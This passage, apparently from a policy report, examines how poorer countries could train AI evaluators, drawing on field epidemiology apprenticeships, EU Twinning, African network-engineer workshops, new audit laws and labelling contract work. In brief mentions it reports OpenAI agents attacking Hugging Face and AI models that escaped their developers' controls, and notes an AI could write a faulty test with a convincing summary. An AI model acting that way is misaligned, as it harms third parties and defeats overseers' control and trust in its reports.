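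Checking AI markers requires a few careful people for each language and subject, and they have new work whenever the test or the tested system changes. A country might need dozens of these checkers, or perhaps a few hundred if many hospitals and banks test their own systems, but not tens of thousands of labellers. A large open course could still be a good way to find the checkers.

Trainees should know a field and how its users talk, as nurses, teachers, bank complaint handlers and court clerks do. Their training should include writing a marking scheme and catching an automated marker's mistakes. Even if AI does the programming, each team needs somebody who can read the code, because an AI system that writes a faulty test can also write a convincing summary of the results.

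Courses should keep some hand labelling even where software could do it. People learn what a bad answer looks like by reading hundreds of them. If AI takes over the simple work entirely, beginners will lose the practice that prepares them for test design.

No Indian institution belonged to the network that ran the joint tests, so fluent speakers at other countries' institutes had to check the Telugu and Hindi results. But the Indian Institute of Technology Madras has sent a team of Hindi-speaking testers to both of Singapore's challenges, so some people suited to this work have already taken part in similar exercises.

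## Apprenticeship and institutional twinning in other fields

Some evaluation work, such as auditing a hospital's software or testing for dangerous capabilities, is hard to learn outside an institution that does it. Public health has a similar problem. A doctor can read about cholera at home, but learns to investigate an outbreak by visiting the affected villages, tracing the cases and having an experienced investigator check the conclusions. Health ministries in many countries train such investigators as apprentices. The European Union (EU) sends officials from its member states to work inside neighbouring governments. Africa's network engineers have trained one another at yearly workshops. Researchers or consultants have studied all three, though few of their studies separate the effect of the training from other influences.

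### Apprentices in the health ministry

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began training "disease detectives" on real outbreaks in 1951. It has since backed similar schemes abroad, known as Field Epidemiology Training Programs. Flint, Housen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of field epidemiology training programs*, count 98 of them, with more than 20,000 graduates. Flint, White and colleagues (2026), in *Building public health capacity*, report more than 40,000 people trained, so the two counts must differ in whom they include.

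Trainees usually spend 75% to 80% of their time in the field and the rest in class. Under a mentor's supervision, they analyse disease reports, investigate outbreaks and study problems that matter to the department hosting them. Many countries offer three levels of training, lasting three months, six to twelve months and two years.

Africa's first two-year programmes opened in Zimbabwe in 1993 and Uganda in 1994. The health ministries ran them with universities and local governments, and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, helped fund them. Applicants needed at least two years' work experience after their first degree. Trainees spent just over a quarter of their time in class and the rest working in a ministry department, such as disease surveillance or immunisation, or in a provincial or district health office. Zimbabwe's trainees presented their work to ministry officials every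 month.

Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues (2010), in *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa*, traced the 261 graduates of the Ugandan and Zimbabwean programmes who had enrolled by 2004. They found 223 (85%) working in their home country, 105 of them for health ministries. The share working at home was about 90% for Uganda and 76% for Zimbabwe. Of the 26 graduates in Zimbabwe's first five classes, only 11 were still working at home, 11 had gone abroad and four had died. Everyone from its last four classes had stayed, but those graduates had had the least time to leave.

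These figures come from the programmes' own databases, and several of the researchers worked for the African network that the programmes belong to. The researchers compare the 85% with studies that found about 40% of African medical graduates had moved abroad. The comparison is not quite fair, because people who have worked at home for two years are less likely to emigrate than new graduates.

One of the researchers' explanations for the high figure is still convincing. When they set up each programme, the ministry and the university agreed on its graduates' careers, so posts were waiting for them. None of the AI safety programmes in South Africa or the Philippines has advertised anything similar. The ministries also shared the costs by providing training sites and mentors and paying tuition fees. The classes were small, averaging about 16 people a year in Uganda and seven in Zimbabwe. But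 a country that needs a few dozen evaluators, or a few hundred at most, could train them at Uganda's pace within ten or twenty years, and sooner if it added shorter courses.

### Three months in Ethiopia, nine in Papua New Guinea

Ethiopia uses the three-month level to train district disease surveillance officials. CDC, the World Health Organization (WHO) and others support the course, and the Ethiopian Public Health Institute hosts it. Kebebew, Takele and colleagues (2022) describe the timetable in *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of the Field Epidemiology Training Program-Frontline in Ethiopia*. Trainees start with a workshop of six or seven days on handling surveillance data and investigating outbreaks. They return to their districts to practise on their own records, come back for a five-day workshop, do more fieldwork and finish with a two-day workshop. The fieldwork takes eight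 to ten weeks in all. Trainees write a report summarising local disease data, visit clinics and check the quality of the data the clinics send in.

The officers keep their jobs throughout and must be willing to stay in them for at least a year after enrolling. About 250 officers, roughly a quarter of the country's district surveillance officers, graduated between December 2017 and March 2019.

In September 2019, the researchers compared 74 graduates with 76 untrained officers, mostly from neighbouring districts. The graduates' weekly reports were more often complete (92% vs. 84%) and on time (87% vs. 80%). More graduates had produced a bulletin on local disease (55% vs. 33%), and far more used a spreadsheet to manage their data (87% vs. 47%). Graduates were no more likely to have investigated cases of the most urgent diseases, which more than 90% of both groups had done.

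The graduates had finished the course between six and 21 months earlier, so this is better evidence that a skill lasts than the trials of online courses provide. It also measures work done on the job instead of exam scores. The weak point is the comparison group. The researchers call their study randomised, but they randomly selected only whom to interview, not who took the course. The graduates had about a year more experience than the untrained officers, and 85% of them had taken another basic surveillance course, compared with 49% of the untrained officers. The researchers interviewed only graduates who still held the post, and all the authors worked for CDC or the institute hosting the programme.

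Ethiopia wanted a graduate in every district but could not train everyone at once, so it could have run a much fairer test by drawing lots to decide which districts went first.

Papua New Guinea's nine-month programme is probably the easiest to copy for training AI evaluators, because it takes people away from their work the least. Trainees keep their government posts, are away only for workshops, and may spend up to 10% of their time, about half a day a week, on a field project. A mentor helps each trainee in person at the workshops and remotely between them. Some of the early trainees had never used a computer. The health department designed the programme with WHO and CDC, and local staff have gradually taken over the teaching, mentoring and management.

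Flint and colleagues surveyed all 75 people who graduated from the programme between 2013 and 2019, and 49 replied. About four in five respondents worked for the government, and 32 had been promoted since the course. Together they reported investigating 588 outbreaks. Some of the evaluators work for the department that runs the programme, and mid-career officials might well have been promoted without it. But the survey reached graduates four to ten years after they finished, much longer than anyone has followed the graduates of AI safety programmes.

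The graduates gave mentoring between workshops their lowest marks. Of those who answered, 74% rated it good, compared with 87% for mentoring at workshops and 98% for the training content. The lower rating matters for any plan to place a trainee evaluator in a hospital under a mentor in another country. Meeting in person a few times a year would probably help.

### Where apprenticeships go wrong

Two-year programmes can lose many of their trainees. Papua New Guinea's advanced course, which ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, graduated 17 of the 30 people who started, according to *Building epidemiological capacity to strengthen health systems*. In South Africa's first three classes, all 30 trainees completed the training, but by 2011 only 19 had graduated from the university that awards the degree. The programme's own figures, in *Public health systems strengthening in Africa*, show 24 of the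 30 working in the country's public health sector. The South African figures suggest that the degree, which may help people win promotion, is harder to finish than the job training.

Finishing field epidemiology training doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the graduate's skills. Flint and colleagues reviewed 16 published evaluations and found that senior managers often made poor use of graduates because they didn't understand what field epidemiologists could do. Graduates in Papua New Guinea complained of the same thing, and of jealous colleagues. *Public health emergency response through field epidemiology training and rapid response teams* (2026) reports that some trainees elsewhere ended up in lower posts because their employers had filled their jobs while they were away. Staff of Yemen's programme concluded in *Yemen Advanced Field Epidemiology Training Program* that it would keep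 more graduates if public health salaries and working conditions improved.

The same problems could affect a hospital's first AI evaluator, whose findings may embarrass the colleague who bought the chatbot. Training one or two managers alongside each evaluator might help and would be cheap.

The evidence that these programmes improve public health is weaker than their reputation suggests. Only four of the 16 evaluations looked at long-term effects, and only the Ethiopian study compared graduates with untrained staff doing the same job. Flint and colleagues suspect that unfavourable evaluations more often go unpublished, and know of some confidential ones. They also list cases in which trainees' work led to action, such as a cholera investigation in the Philippines that led to repairs to water systems. Such cases show that good investigations matter, but other people might also have been able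 to do them.

### When the main funder changes its mind

Many of these programmes depend on American money. In January 2025, Nepal cancelled a three-month outbreak investigation course for doctors after the US aid agency, USAID, withdrew the 6 million rupees it had promised (The Kathmandu Post, *Trump's aid freeze halts outbreak investigation training for doctors*, 2025).

CDC's work abroad may change more fundamentally. Until now, the State Department has typically given CDC about $2 billion a year from PEPFAR, America's global HIV programme, and CDC has worked with each country to decide how to spend it. The money also helped pay for laboratories and for training disease detectives. Mandavilli (2026) reports in *New Plan Scales Back C.D.C.'s Work on Diseases Abroad* that the State Department planned to replace this budget from 1 October 2026 with a menu of 34 services that countries would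 choose and pay for. Countries that receive more than $125 million in American aid would have to buy the training for disease detectives, but only nine of the countries that had signed new aid agreements received that much. Current and former officials expected many governments to buy as little as they could.

The State Department said the plan would not harm CDC's work and that it expected the agency's overseas funding to rise. In October, CDC closed two offices in Africa, according to *CDC closes 2 offices in Africa* (Twenter, 2026).

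Some funding comes from other sources. In August 2025, Sierra Leone was preparing its first two-year programme with support from the World Bank's Pandemic Fund and technical help from CDC, according to the *Success Stories* page of AFENET, the African programmes' network. A programme that had to find a new funder every few years would still struggle to keep experienced mentors. An AI version could face a worse problem, because its natural funders include AI companies whose products its apprentices would test.

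### How the European Union lends its officials

Apprenticeships train individuals, while twinning tries to improve whole institutions. The EU started its Twinning programme in 1998 to help candidate countries prepare for membership, and later opened it to neighbours in North Africa, the Middle East and eastern Europe. Projects cover subjects such as tax, public audit, energy and anti-corruption work.

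The European Commission's *What is Twinning?* explains how a project works. An institution in a partner country sets out the specific results it wants, such as better checks on public spending, and a call for proposals goes to every EU member state. A committee that includes the partner country's representatives then picks one state or a group of them. The winner posts an official, the resident adviser, to the partner institution for the whole project, to work alongside a local counterpart. EU Neighbours East gives the length of this posting as 12 to 36 months. Other officials from member states come for shorter visits. The Commission reviews each project six to twelve months after it ends.

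The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Twinning instrument in the period 2010-2017* (2019), written by outside consultants, counted 527 projects in 20 countries at a total contracted cost of €556.1 million. Excluding a smaller, cheaper kind of project, the average cost was about €1.2 million. Most of the projects the consultants examined achieved their required results, but evidence of long-term impact was "more elusive", especially in complicated fields where much else was changing. The consultants thought Twinning worked best when an institution had a clear practical need and some existing capacity, and when the project was part of a larger reform.

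Given that finding, a country without an AI evaluation team could not expect a visiting adviser to create one. It would make more sense to hire and train a few people first, then find a twinning partner for them.

The consultants also found that interest in Twinning was declining. Of the 639 project descriptions circulated from 2010 to 2017, about one in six did not lead to a project, leaving 527 projects. In some cases no member state made an offer. Member states had tight budgets, and their administrations were reluctant to lose important staff for several years. Partner countries had often consulted too little before requesting a project and did not always consider how much change their institutions could absorb. Few people followed up on projects after they ended, so good results seldom spread elsewhere.

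Many of the EU's partner countries also want to join it and must meet its standards first, an incentive that AI safety institutes cannot offer. The European Commission's activity report for 2024 still presents Twinning largely as a way to prepare the western Balkans for closer integration. A health ministry in Nairobi has no comparable reason to reorganise itself around another country's methods for testing AI.

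Poorer countries also use twinning among themselves or within their borders. *Accelerating the performance of district health systems towards achieving UHC* (Argaw, Desta and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme that paired stronger Ethiopian health districts with weaker ones. Its evaluators included staff of the USAID-funded project behind the scheme. *Twinning Partnership Network*, a paper about Rwanda, reports that health services that tried twinning ran into unclear goals, costly travel and allowances, and doubts about how organisers chose who went on the visits. The paper also warns that equal partnership takes time when one side performs much better than the other.

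It is hard to say how much twinning adds to ordinary mentoring. *Using standard and institutional mentorship models to implement SLMTA in Kenya* compares government laboratories twinned with research laboratories to others that had standard mentors, but reports that there were too few laboratories for a statistical test. The twinned laboratories also got more contact time, and one was on the same campus as its partner, so any advantage might come from seeing experienced people more often.

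### Network engineers who teach each other

The African Network Operators Group (AfNOG), founded in 1999, is the closest of these cases to computing. It trained engineers from internet companies, universities and other organisations across the continent. In 2008 it paid Interisle Consulting Group to review its work. The resulting *Independent Review of the African Network Operators Group (AfNOG)* (2008) drew on interviews with 25 people, many of them at that year's workshop in Rabat.

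The 2008 event began with two days on Unix, the family of operating systems that many servers use. Participants then took a five-day laboratory course on running servers, building internet services or designing networks. One of the courses was taught in French. Two days of shorter, advanced tutorials followed, along with a meeting where engineers from competing companies discussed technical problems. Most participants already ran networks for a living, so they could use what they learned when they went home.

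More than 600 people from 40 African countries took part in the first eight years, and another 150 in 2008, when AfNOG accepted about 30% of applicants. Each place cost about $4,000, including travel, and the standard fee was $1,600. Fees covered about a quarter of the budget, and sponsors, including Canada's IDRC, paid the rest.

AfNOG's main strength was producing its own teachers. Instructors watched for students who might teach well and recruited them for later years. All the instructors were volunteers, and they told students that they now had a duty to teach others. The reviewers advised AfNOG to keep using volunteers, partly because a student is more likely to accept that duty from someone who has travelled across Africa to teach for free.

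Relying on volunteers also limited AfNOG's growth. One of them worked more than 20 hours a week for six to eight weeks before each workshop. The same few people had to raise the money every year, and the reviewers thought burnout was almost inevitable. They did not believe AfNOG could hold several workshops a year just by asking its volunteers to do more. They recommended paid programme managers and a package of teaching materials and tools that would let engineers start their own national groups.

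At least one such group, Nigeria's ngNOG, has lasted. It was formed in 2006 and aimed partly to prepare people for AfNOG's more advanced courses, according to the Internet Society's *Network Operators Groups in Africa Share Their Stories* (2017). ngNOG's *Impact Analysis* describes workshops the group held in 2025, where engineers learned to route traffic between networks and monitor their own.

Nobody seems to have measured how the training affected the engineers' skills or careers. The reviewers found that AfNOG did not systematically keep in touch with former students. Participants praised the courses, but they had chosen to apply and were still at the event or had recently attended one. AfNOG is therefore evidence only that a volunteer community can keep technical training going for years and pass the teaching on to new people.

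AI evaluators could borrow much of AfNOG's format. A yearly African workshop could teach people who already test software or handle complaints about a chatbot, and its organizers could choose the next instructors from among them. Much of the teaching material is already free. The format would need a follow-up, such as having two participants from different countries check each other's next evaluation, because evaluators may not notice when their own tests are bad.

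### What twinned safety institutes would do

An AI version could combine an apprenticeship for staff with a twinning project between their institute and a more experienced one. Kenya's institute is the obvious example, because it has written tasks for the international network's joint tests but has no public record of running them. The EU's steps would carry over fairly well:

| Step | What the two institutes could do |
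|---|---|
| Needs assessment | Go through a past joint test together and list the steps that Kenya's staff could not do alone, and whether the obstacle was skill, equipment or permission |
| Joint plan | Agree on a result that outsiders can check, for example that Kenya reruns its fraud tasks on a newer model and publishes the scores |
| Long secondment | Post an experienced evaluator to Nairobi for 12 to 24 months, with a Kenyan counterpart, and bring in specialists for a week or two at a time |
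| Shared work | Test systems that Kenyan clinics, banks and ministries already use, with the visitor leading the first tests and Kenyan staff the later ones |
| Exit | Have Kenyan staff run one complete evaluation alone while the adviser is still there to help, then test the team again a year after the adviser leaves |

The joint plan would also need to include the terms Adan and colleagues want for the joint tests, such as access to computing power and the right to publish separately. Otherwise, Kenya might learn to run somebody else's evaluations on the partner's cloud account and lose access to them when the project ends.

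The three levels of epidemiology training fit the ladder of evaluation tasks quite well. A three-month course could teach a nurse or bank employee to probe a chatbot and label its answers. Nine months would give trainees time to run test suites and design a small test. Learning to test agents and conduct audits would probably take two years. At every level, trainees would keep their jobs and practise on systems their employer uses. They should have a written promise that their post will still be there at the end.

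Finding enough real work for trainees would be harder than in epidemiology. Outbreaks happen whether or not a ministry has investigators, and international rules require governments to watch for them. By contrast, a hospital may use one chatbot, and its managers may see no reason to test it. The twinned institute could start by asking a few public services to send it every complaint they receive about an AI system. That would give trainees cases to investigate, some of them serious.

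Safety institutes are so small that posting one experienced evaluator abroad for two years could take away 2% or 3% of the lending institute's staff, and much more of its expertise in some subjects. Even EU administrations, which are far larger, hesitate to lend staff. The European Commission's *Twinning Manual* (2022) allows countries to bid together and to use temporary recruits and retired officials. Similarly, two or three safety institutes could share a posting, or one could hire a former employee to fill it.

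Secrecy would limit what the visiting adviser could teach, because the adviser could not give Kenya access to unreleased models or share details of weapons-related tests with unvetted staff. Most work on fraud, health advice and local languages doesn't require such access or details. Kenya would still have little say in whether a company releases a new model.

AI tools also change a lot in two years, so an adviser who kept to a fixed curriculum would soon be teaching outdated ones. The partners should review the plan every few months. The skills most worth passing on, such as noticing that a score must be wrong or choosing a fair comparison, change more slowly than the software.

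### Whether any institute has started

No AI safety institute seems to have announced a long-term posting of staff to an institute in a poorer country. Existing formal partnerships are mostly between rich countries. The British and American institutes signed the first in April 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In May 2026, Britain signed an agreement with Australia while Australia was still setting up its own institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two will share expertise, including on how to test AI systems. An established institute helping a new one is close to twinning, but the overview doesn't mention staff secondments.

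Poorer countries have mostly received training or money. The London School of Economics, with Britain's foreign ministry, ran programmes on AI governance for policymakers and technology practitioners in the Philippines and Latin America (LSE, 2026). Participants came from countries including Brazil, Argentina and Chile. The programmes could help officials write better rules, but they did not place evaluators in participants' workplaces. The African Hub in Cape Town has foreign funding, but no partner institute lends it staff.

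The joint tests already provide some of the shared work that twinning needs, and South Korea's institute has moved on to a follow-up project with Singapore's. Kenya could ask for a similar project, starting with a six-month posting and one test that Kenya runs itself. If no institute can spare anyone for that long, South Korea's staff might still be good partners for shorter visits, because they learned to run the tests recently enough to remember what was difficult.

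## Whether trained evaluators find work at home

Apprenticeships in public health work partly because the jobs already exist. Ethiopia's surveillance officers held their posts before the course began, and the ministries in Uganda and Zimbabwe had planned careers for graduates. Someone who learns AI evaluation online in Nairobi or Manila has no similar assurance of a job. They may find work with a company that has to pay for audits, a safety organisation that is hiring, or AI developers abroad who need contractors, but otherwise they may have to emigrate.

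### What the new audit laws require

A law can create work for evaluators by making companies pay for audits. Several American states passed laws on independent checks of AI in 2026, but most of their provisions regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two such laws on 9 September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The better known, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organisations", which must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. It also requires the agency to set up working groups on standards, according to the official summary on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark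 Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

An early version of SB 813 contained a provision that would have given companies a strong reason to pay for these checks, but legislators dropped it. If an approved body had certified a model, courts hearing injury claims would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from offering or conducting "covered" audits from that date. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes these as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must pay a yearly fee and have no interest in the company they audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The official summary includes no residency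 requirement for auditors, so a firm in Manila may be able to register.

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted that state law did not yet require independent AI audits. Judging by their summaries, September's laws don't require them either.

Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, including its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The company must publish a redacted report, and it can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

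The duty covers only developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and have trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Few companies meet both conditions. If a dozen did and each needed a team of ten, that would make 120 jobs, or fewer if one team served several clients. Auditors must also have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which few people can show unless they have worked on such a model.

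Much AI audit work may go to accountants, since it involves checking controls and records. California partly exempts licensed accountants from its new rules on reporting and independence because they already answer to a professional board. The largest accounting firms send a good deal of routine work to their offices in India, so some AI audit work could go there too, though the firms would probably train their own staff for it.

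Large investigations may also need fewer junior staff than their size suggests. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages in six days, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Beginners might once have done some of that reading. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, complained that unproven tools were making up for far too little human time. That is a case for hiring more people, but somebody would have to pay them.

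Demand for evaluators could still grow considerably. Virginia approved its own framework for verification organisations in April 2026. OpenAI supported both Californian laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified outsiders. The software industry's trade association opposed the Californian laws, partly because national and international standards are still developing. But people finishing a course this year can't count on jobs that legislation might create several years from now.

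### Who may evaluate for Europe

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to the most powerful models, although its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Act also requires developers to assess the risks of these models, and the EU treats outside evaluators as a key part of that.

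The AI Office is working out how to score those evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It chose 20 organisations for a July workshop on the subject, and experts from 19 took part. The criteria included experience of high-quality evaluations of such models, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. That criterion is sensible for a regulator, but it would make it hard for a new group in Nairobi to get paid to evaluate a powerful model until it had already evaluated one. The joint tests run by the international network of safety institutes may be the group's best way to get that experience.

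Europe also has a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the AI Office and can warn it about dangerous models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 people, at least four fifths of whom must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. All 60 were appointed on 1 June 2026, so people from the rest of the world can hold at most 12 seats, and a Kenyan would be competing for one with Americans, Britons and Canadians.

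The rule depends on nationality, not residence, so a Brazilian with an Italian passport counts as European. Members serve two-year terms and are paid for particular tasks, so people in poorer countries lose few jobs by being excluded, but they lose more influence. Members recently contributed to questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their controls, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. One question was whether the incidents had affected the EU. That is a natural question for a European regulator, but no panel member is responsible for asking about effects in countries such as Nigeria.

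The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers can check most of these systems themselves. Outside checks mainly apply to some biometric systems and to products, such as medical devices, that already needed them. The outside body must normally be established in an EU country, although the Act allows for agreements with other governments. In a 2025 proposal circulated by the Council of the EU, the Commission complained of delays in approving these bodies and suggested starting the high-risk rules only once standards or other guidance were available.

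### Legal duties in Brazil, India and Kenya

Poorer countries have few laws that require AI audits, but their data protection laws come close to doing so. Brazil's data protection authority can audit an automated system for discrimination if the operator refuses to explain it on trade secret grounds. Brazil's Senate passed a broader AI bill in December 2024 that would require impact assessments for high-risk systems, but it also needed the lower house's approval.

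India's rules of November 2025 will require yearly audits of large organisations that the government designates as significant users of personal data. These organisations will also have to check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Both requirements take effect after an 18-month transition. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance and allows the Data Commissioner to audit their systems.

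These laws could provide steadier work than the American ones, because they apply to banks, hospitals and phone companies, not just a few AI developers. They are also narrower than AI evaluation, so a lawyer could complete a data protection audit of Jacaranda's chatbot without finding out how often it misses a haemorrhage. An evaluator would probably find this work by joining a team of lawyers and accountants and testing the software for them. Regulators could help by saying in their guidance that checking software should include testing it.

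A market can also grow without a general audit law, as Britain's hundreds of AI assurance firms show. Many of their clients were probably businesses that wanted to reassure customers or foreign regulators. Kenya has fewer such businesses, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard's proposal that development funders require independent evaluation looks promising.

### What safety organisations want to hire

AI safety nonprofits and research groups are other possible employers. BlueDot interviewed more than ten of their hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers struggled most to find people who could lead work on their own and cared deeply about AI risk. Most of these organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match technology companies' salaries, and they want people who can start without much help.

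BlueDot has an interest in how people read these findings, because it uses them to promote its own free course, which it says is a strong sign of motivation to employers. But a spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs supports them. It found plenty of programmes that produce young researchers but too few senior people to guide them, and estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Research managers were especially hard to find, although a good one doesn't need to be an outstanding researcher.

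If an organisation has only one experienced evaluator, that person can supervise perhaps two or three beginners before supervision takes up all their time. The organisation would gain nothing from a tenth applicant, however well they did on a course. Hiring managers have reported hundreds of applications for a single post, and one received 670. Even at the low completion rates of MOOCs, a course for 100,000 people would produce roughly three times as many finishers as the year's fellowships, and most of them would compete for the jobs that are already hardest for beginners to get.

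Applicants in poorer countries face extra obstacles. Some employers ask candidates to do a work trial in person for several days, which may require a visa, a long flight and time off work. Employers also look for familiar programmes and references on a CV. Someone who learned alone in Dhaka would have neither, but they could at least show employers what they can do by publishing a good evaluation.

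But experienced professionals take online courses too. The managers told BlueDot that applicants don't need years of AI safety experience if they have a strong record in another field. This suits a bank's head of fraud investigation in Mumbai or a senior midwife in Mombasa much better than a new graduate. Experienced people already know how to lead a project and correct a colleague, so a short course may give them most of what they lack. A mass course for them would help ease the shortage of mentors, while one for students would probably make it worse for some years.

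BlueDot's interviews also cover a small part of the possible market. The managers it interviewed wanted policy specialists and communications staff as well as engineers, and probably few were hiring in Africa or South Asia. A Kenyan hospital that buys a chatbot needs somebody who can test it and explain the result to the medical director. Nobody seems to have surveyed such employers. A course provider could fairly cheaply call 50 hospitals, banks and ministries in one country and ask whether they test their AI systems, who does it, and whether they would pay for help.

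### Labelling and red-teaming as contract work

Many people outside wealthy countries already earn money from the first two tasks on the ladder, probing a model and labelling its answers. They usually work for contractors or online platforms that serve American companies. This work looks like a natural first job for an evaluator, but reported conditions are often poor.

The best-known Kenyan case comes from Billy Perrigo's investigation for TIME, published in January 2023. OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama to label passages describing violence and sexual abuse, to train software to recognise them. The labellers in Nairobi took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that this rate also had to cover its buildings, managers and quality checks. Workers described lasting distress from what they read. Sama ended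 the contract in February 2022, eight months early, and some of the labellers lost their jobs.

A labeller paid $2 an hour would earn about $400 a month for 22 nine-hour shifts. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town paid a stipend more than seven times as large, but very few people move from labelling to research.

Platform work can be even less secure. The Washington Post reported in August 2023 on Filipino freelancers who labelled data through Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. Of the 36 current and former workers the Post interviewed, 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payment for finished work. People with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters, so this doesn't show how common the problem was. In March 2024 Rest of World, a news site, reported that Remotasks had cut off workers in several countries, including Kenya,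 with little explanation.

A better example is Karya, an Indian nonprofit that pays people to record and label speech in Indian languages. According to a 2023 TIME report, it paid at least $5 an hour, close to 20 times the minimum wage. It stopped giving people work once they had earned about $1,500, roughly a year's average income, so that others could have a turn. Karya meant the work to supplement people's income and said openly that it was not a career.

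Red-teaming pays better when the tester has rare knowledge, as a chemist or security specialist does. Local knowledge can be just as rare but seldom pays as well. Paying testers per prompt, as the universities in Ghana and Nigeria did, rewards them for finding many faults quickly and gives them no reason to spend an hour working out why one happened.

Whether contract work leads to better jobs is harder to establish, because nobody appears to have followed labellers for several years. There are reasons to doubt it. Labellers usually see one answer at a time, not the test's purpose or results. Contracts often forbid them to share their work, so they have little to show other employers. AI is also taking over the simplest labelling, which leaves less work for newcomers.

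Kenya's institute is a more hopeful case. Its salaried staff moved from labelling to test design and helped to analyse the results. Contractors could copy some of this by letting experienced labellers rewrite the marking guide, check the automated marker and put their names on the report. Governments and foundations that buy labelling could require this in their contracts, along with prompt payment and counselling for people who handle disturbing material.

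### When people leave

If contract work pays badly and local jobs are few, the most capable graduates may go abroad. The usual objection to training them is that a poor country then loses both the person and whatever it spent on the training. It may also lose the people who would have taught the next class. Many of Zimbabwe's earliest epidemiology graduates went abroad, and AI safety employers are even more concentrated in rich countries.

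This objection matters, but so do the interests of the people who move. They may earn several times as much, and many send money home. It would be unfair to keep evaluators in a country that needs them but has no jobs for them. A foreign charity pays for most AI safety training, so the home country's taxpayers lose less than when a doctor leaves. An evaluator who moves to London can still test Kiswahili chatbots, mentor people in Nairobi or come back later.

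Economists have also found that the chance of emigrating can increase the number of skilled people who stay. Abarcar and Theoharides (2024), in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, studied Filipino nurses as US visa rules changed. When American demand for nurses rose, far more Filipinos enrolled in nursing degrees, and colleges opened new programmes. For each nurse who left, about nine more people became licensed nurses. Most of the new students had switched from other subjects and were more likely to graduate than they otherwise would have been.

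As nursing education expanded, a smaller share of graduates passed the licensing exam, and the Philippines did not have enough nursing jobs for everyone. Licensed nurses often struggled to find paid hospital work in the years after American visas became scarce. So the country gained trained nurses without necessarily getting better-staffed hospitals.

Khanna and Morales (2017) found a similar effect among Indian computer workers in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*. Many Indians studied computing in the hope of an American job, but the United States capped skilled-worker visas. The cap rose to 195,000 a year in the early 2000s and then fell back to 65,000. Many of those who trained stayed in India, and others returned when their visas ended, which helped India's software industry grow until it exported more than America's. The estimated size of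 this effect depends partly on an economic model of what would have happened without the visas, so it is less certain than the increase in training.

A country ends up with more skilled people when the chance of going abroad leads many more people to train and only a few of those trained leave. Suppose 100 people would train even if nobody could emigrate. If a tenth of all trained people then leave, the country needs at least 12 extra trainees to end up with more skilled people than before, because 90% of 112 is just over 100. If half leave, it needs more than 100 extra trainees, and if three quarters leave, more than 300.

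The number of places also has to grow, as it did in the Philippine colleges. If the prospect of a job in London doubled applications to the Cape Town fellowship, the fellowship would still take about ten people, and any of them who then left would be a loss. Small programmes with mentors therefore can't produce this gain by themselves. Mass online courses could, if enough people finish and learn something useful, because they can admit everyone who becomes interested.

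AI evaluation meets the other conditions less well. Foreign demand for nurses and programmers was large enough that teenagers and their parents knew about it and chose degrees accordingly. The safety institutes are tiny by comparison, too small to influence many people's choice of degree. The applications in Cape Town show real interest, but most of the applicants were probably already studying computing or mathematics. India's gain also depended on companies that could employ people who stayed, and evaluators have few such companies at home.

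Each departure also matters more because the field is so small. If 500 of a country's 10,000 programmers leave, others can fill most of their places, but if three of its six people who can design a test leave for London, the remaining three may no longer be able to teach a class. For now, an experienced evaluator's departure is probably a loss for most poorer countries, with little or no rise in training to make up for it.

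That could change if evaluation becomes part of ordinary software work. Someone who learns to test AI systems but doesn't get the job abroad they hoped for could then use the skill at a local bank or outsourcing company. Courses can prepare for this by teaching general statistics and software testing along with AI evaluation. They should also record where graduates live and what work they do a year after finishing. A course that reports only "jobs in AI safety" counts a graduate's move from Lagos to London as a success without showing that Nigeria has lost an evaluator.

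## What a pool of evaluators would cost by each route

Online courses look like a bargain when the price is per learner, but most learners never become evaluators. A funder who wants people testing AI systems in Nairobi or Manila needs the cost of each person who ends up doing that work and keeps doing it. Anyone can estimate it from the cost per entrant and four shares:

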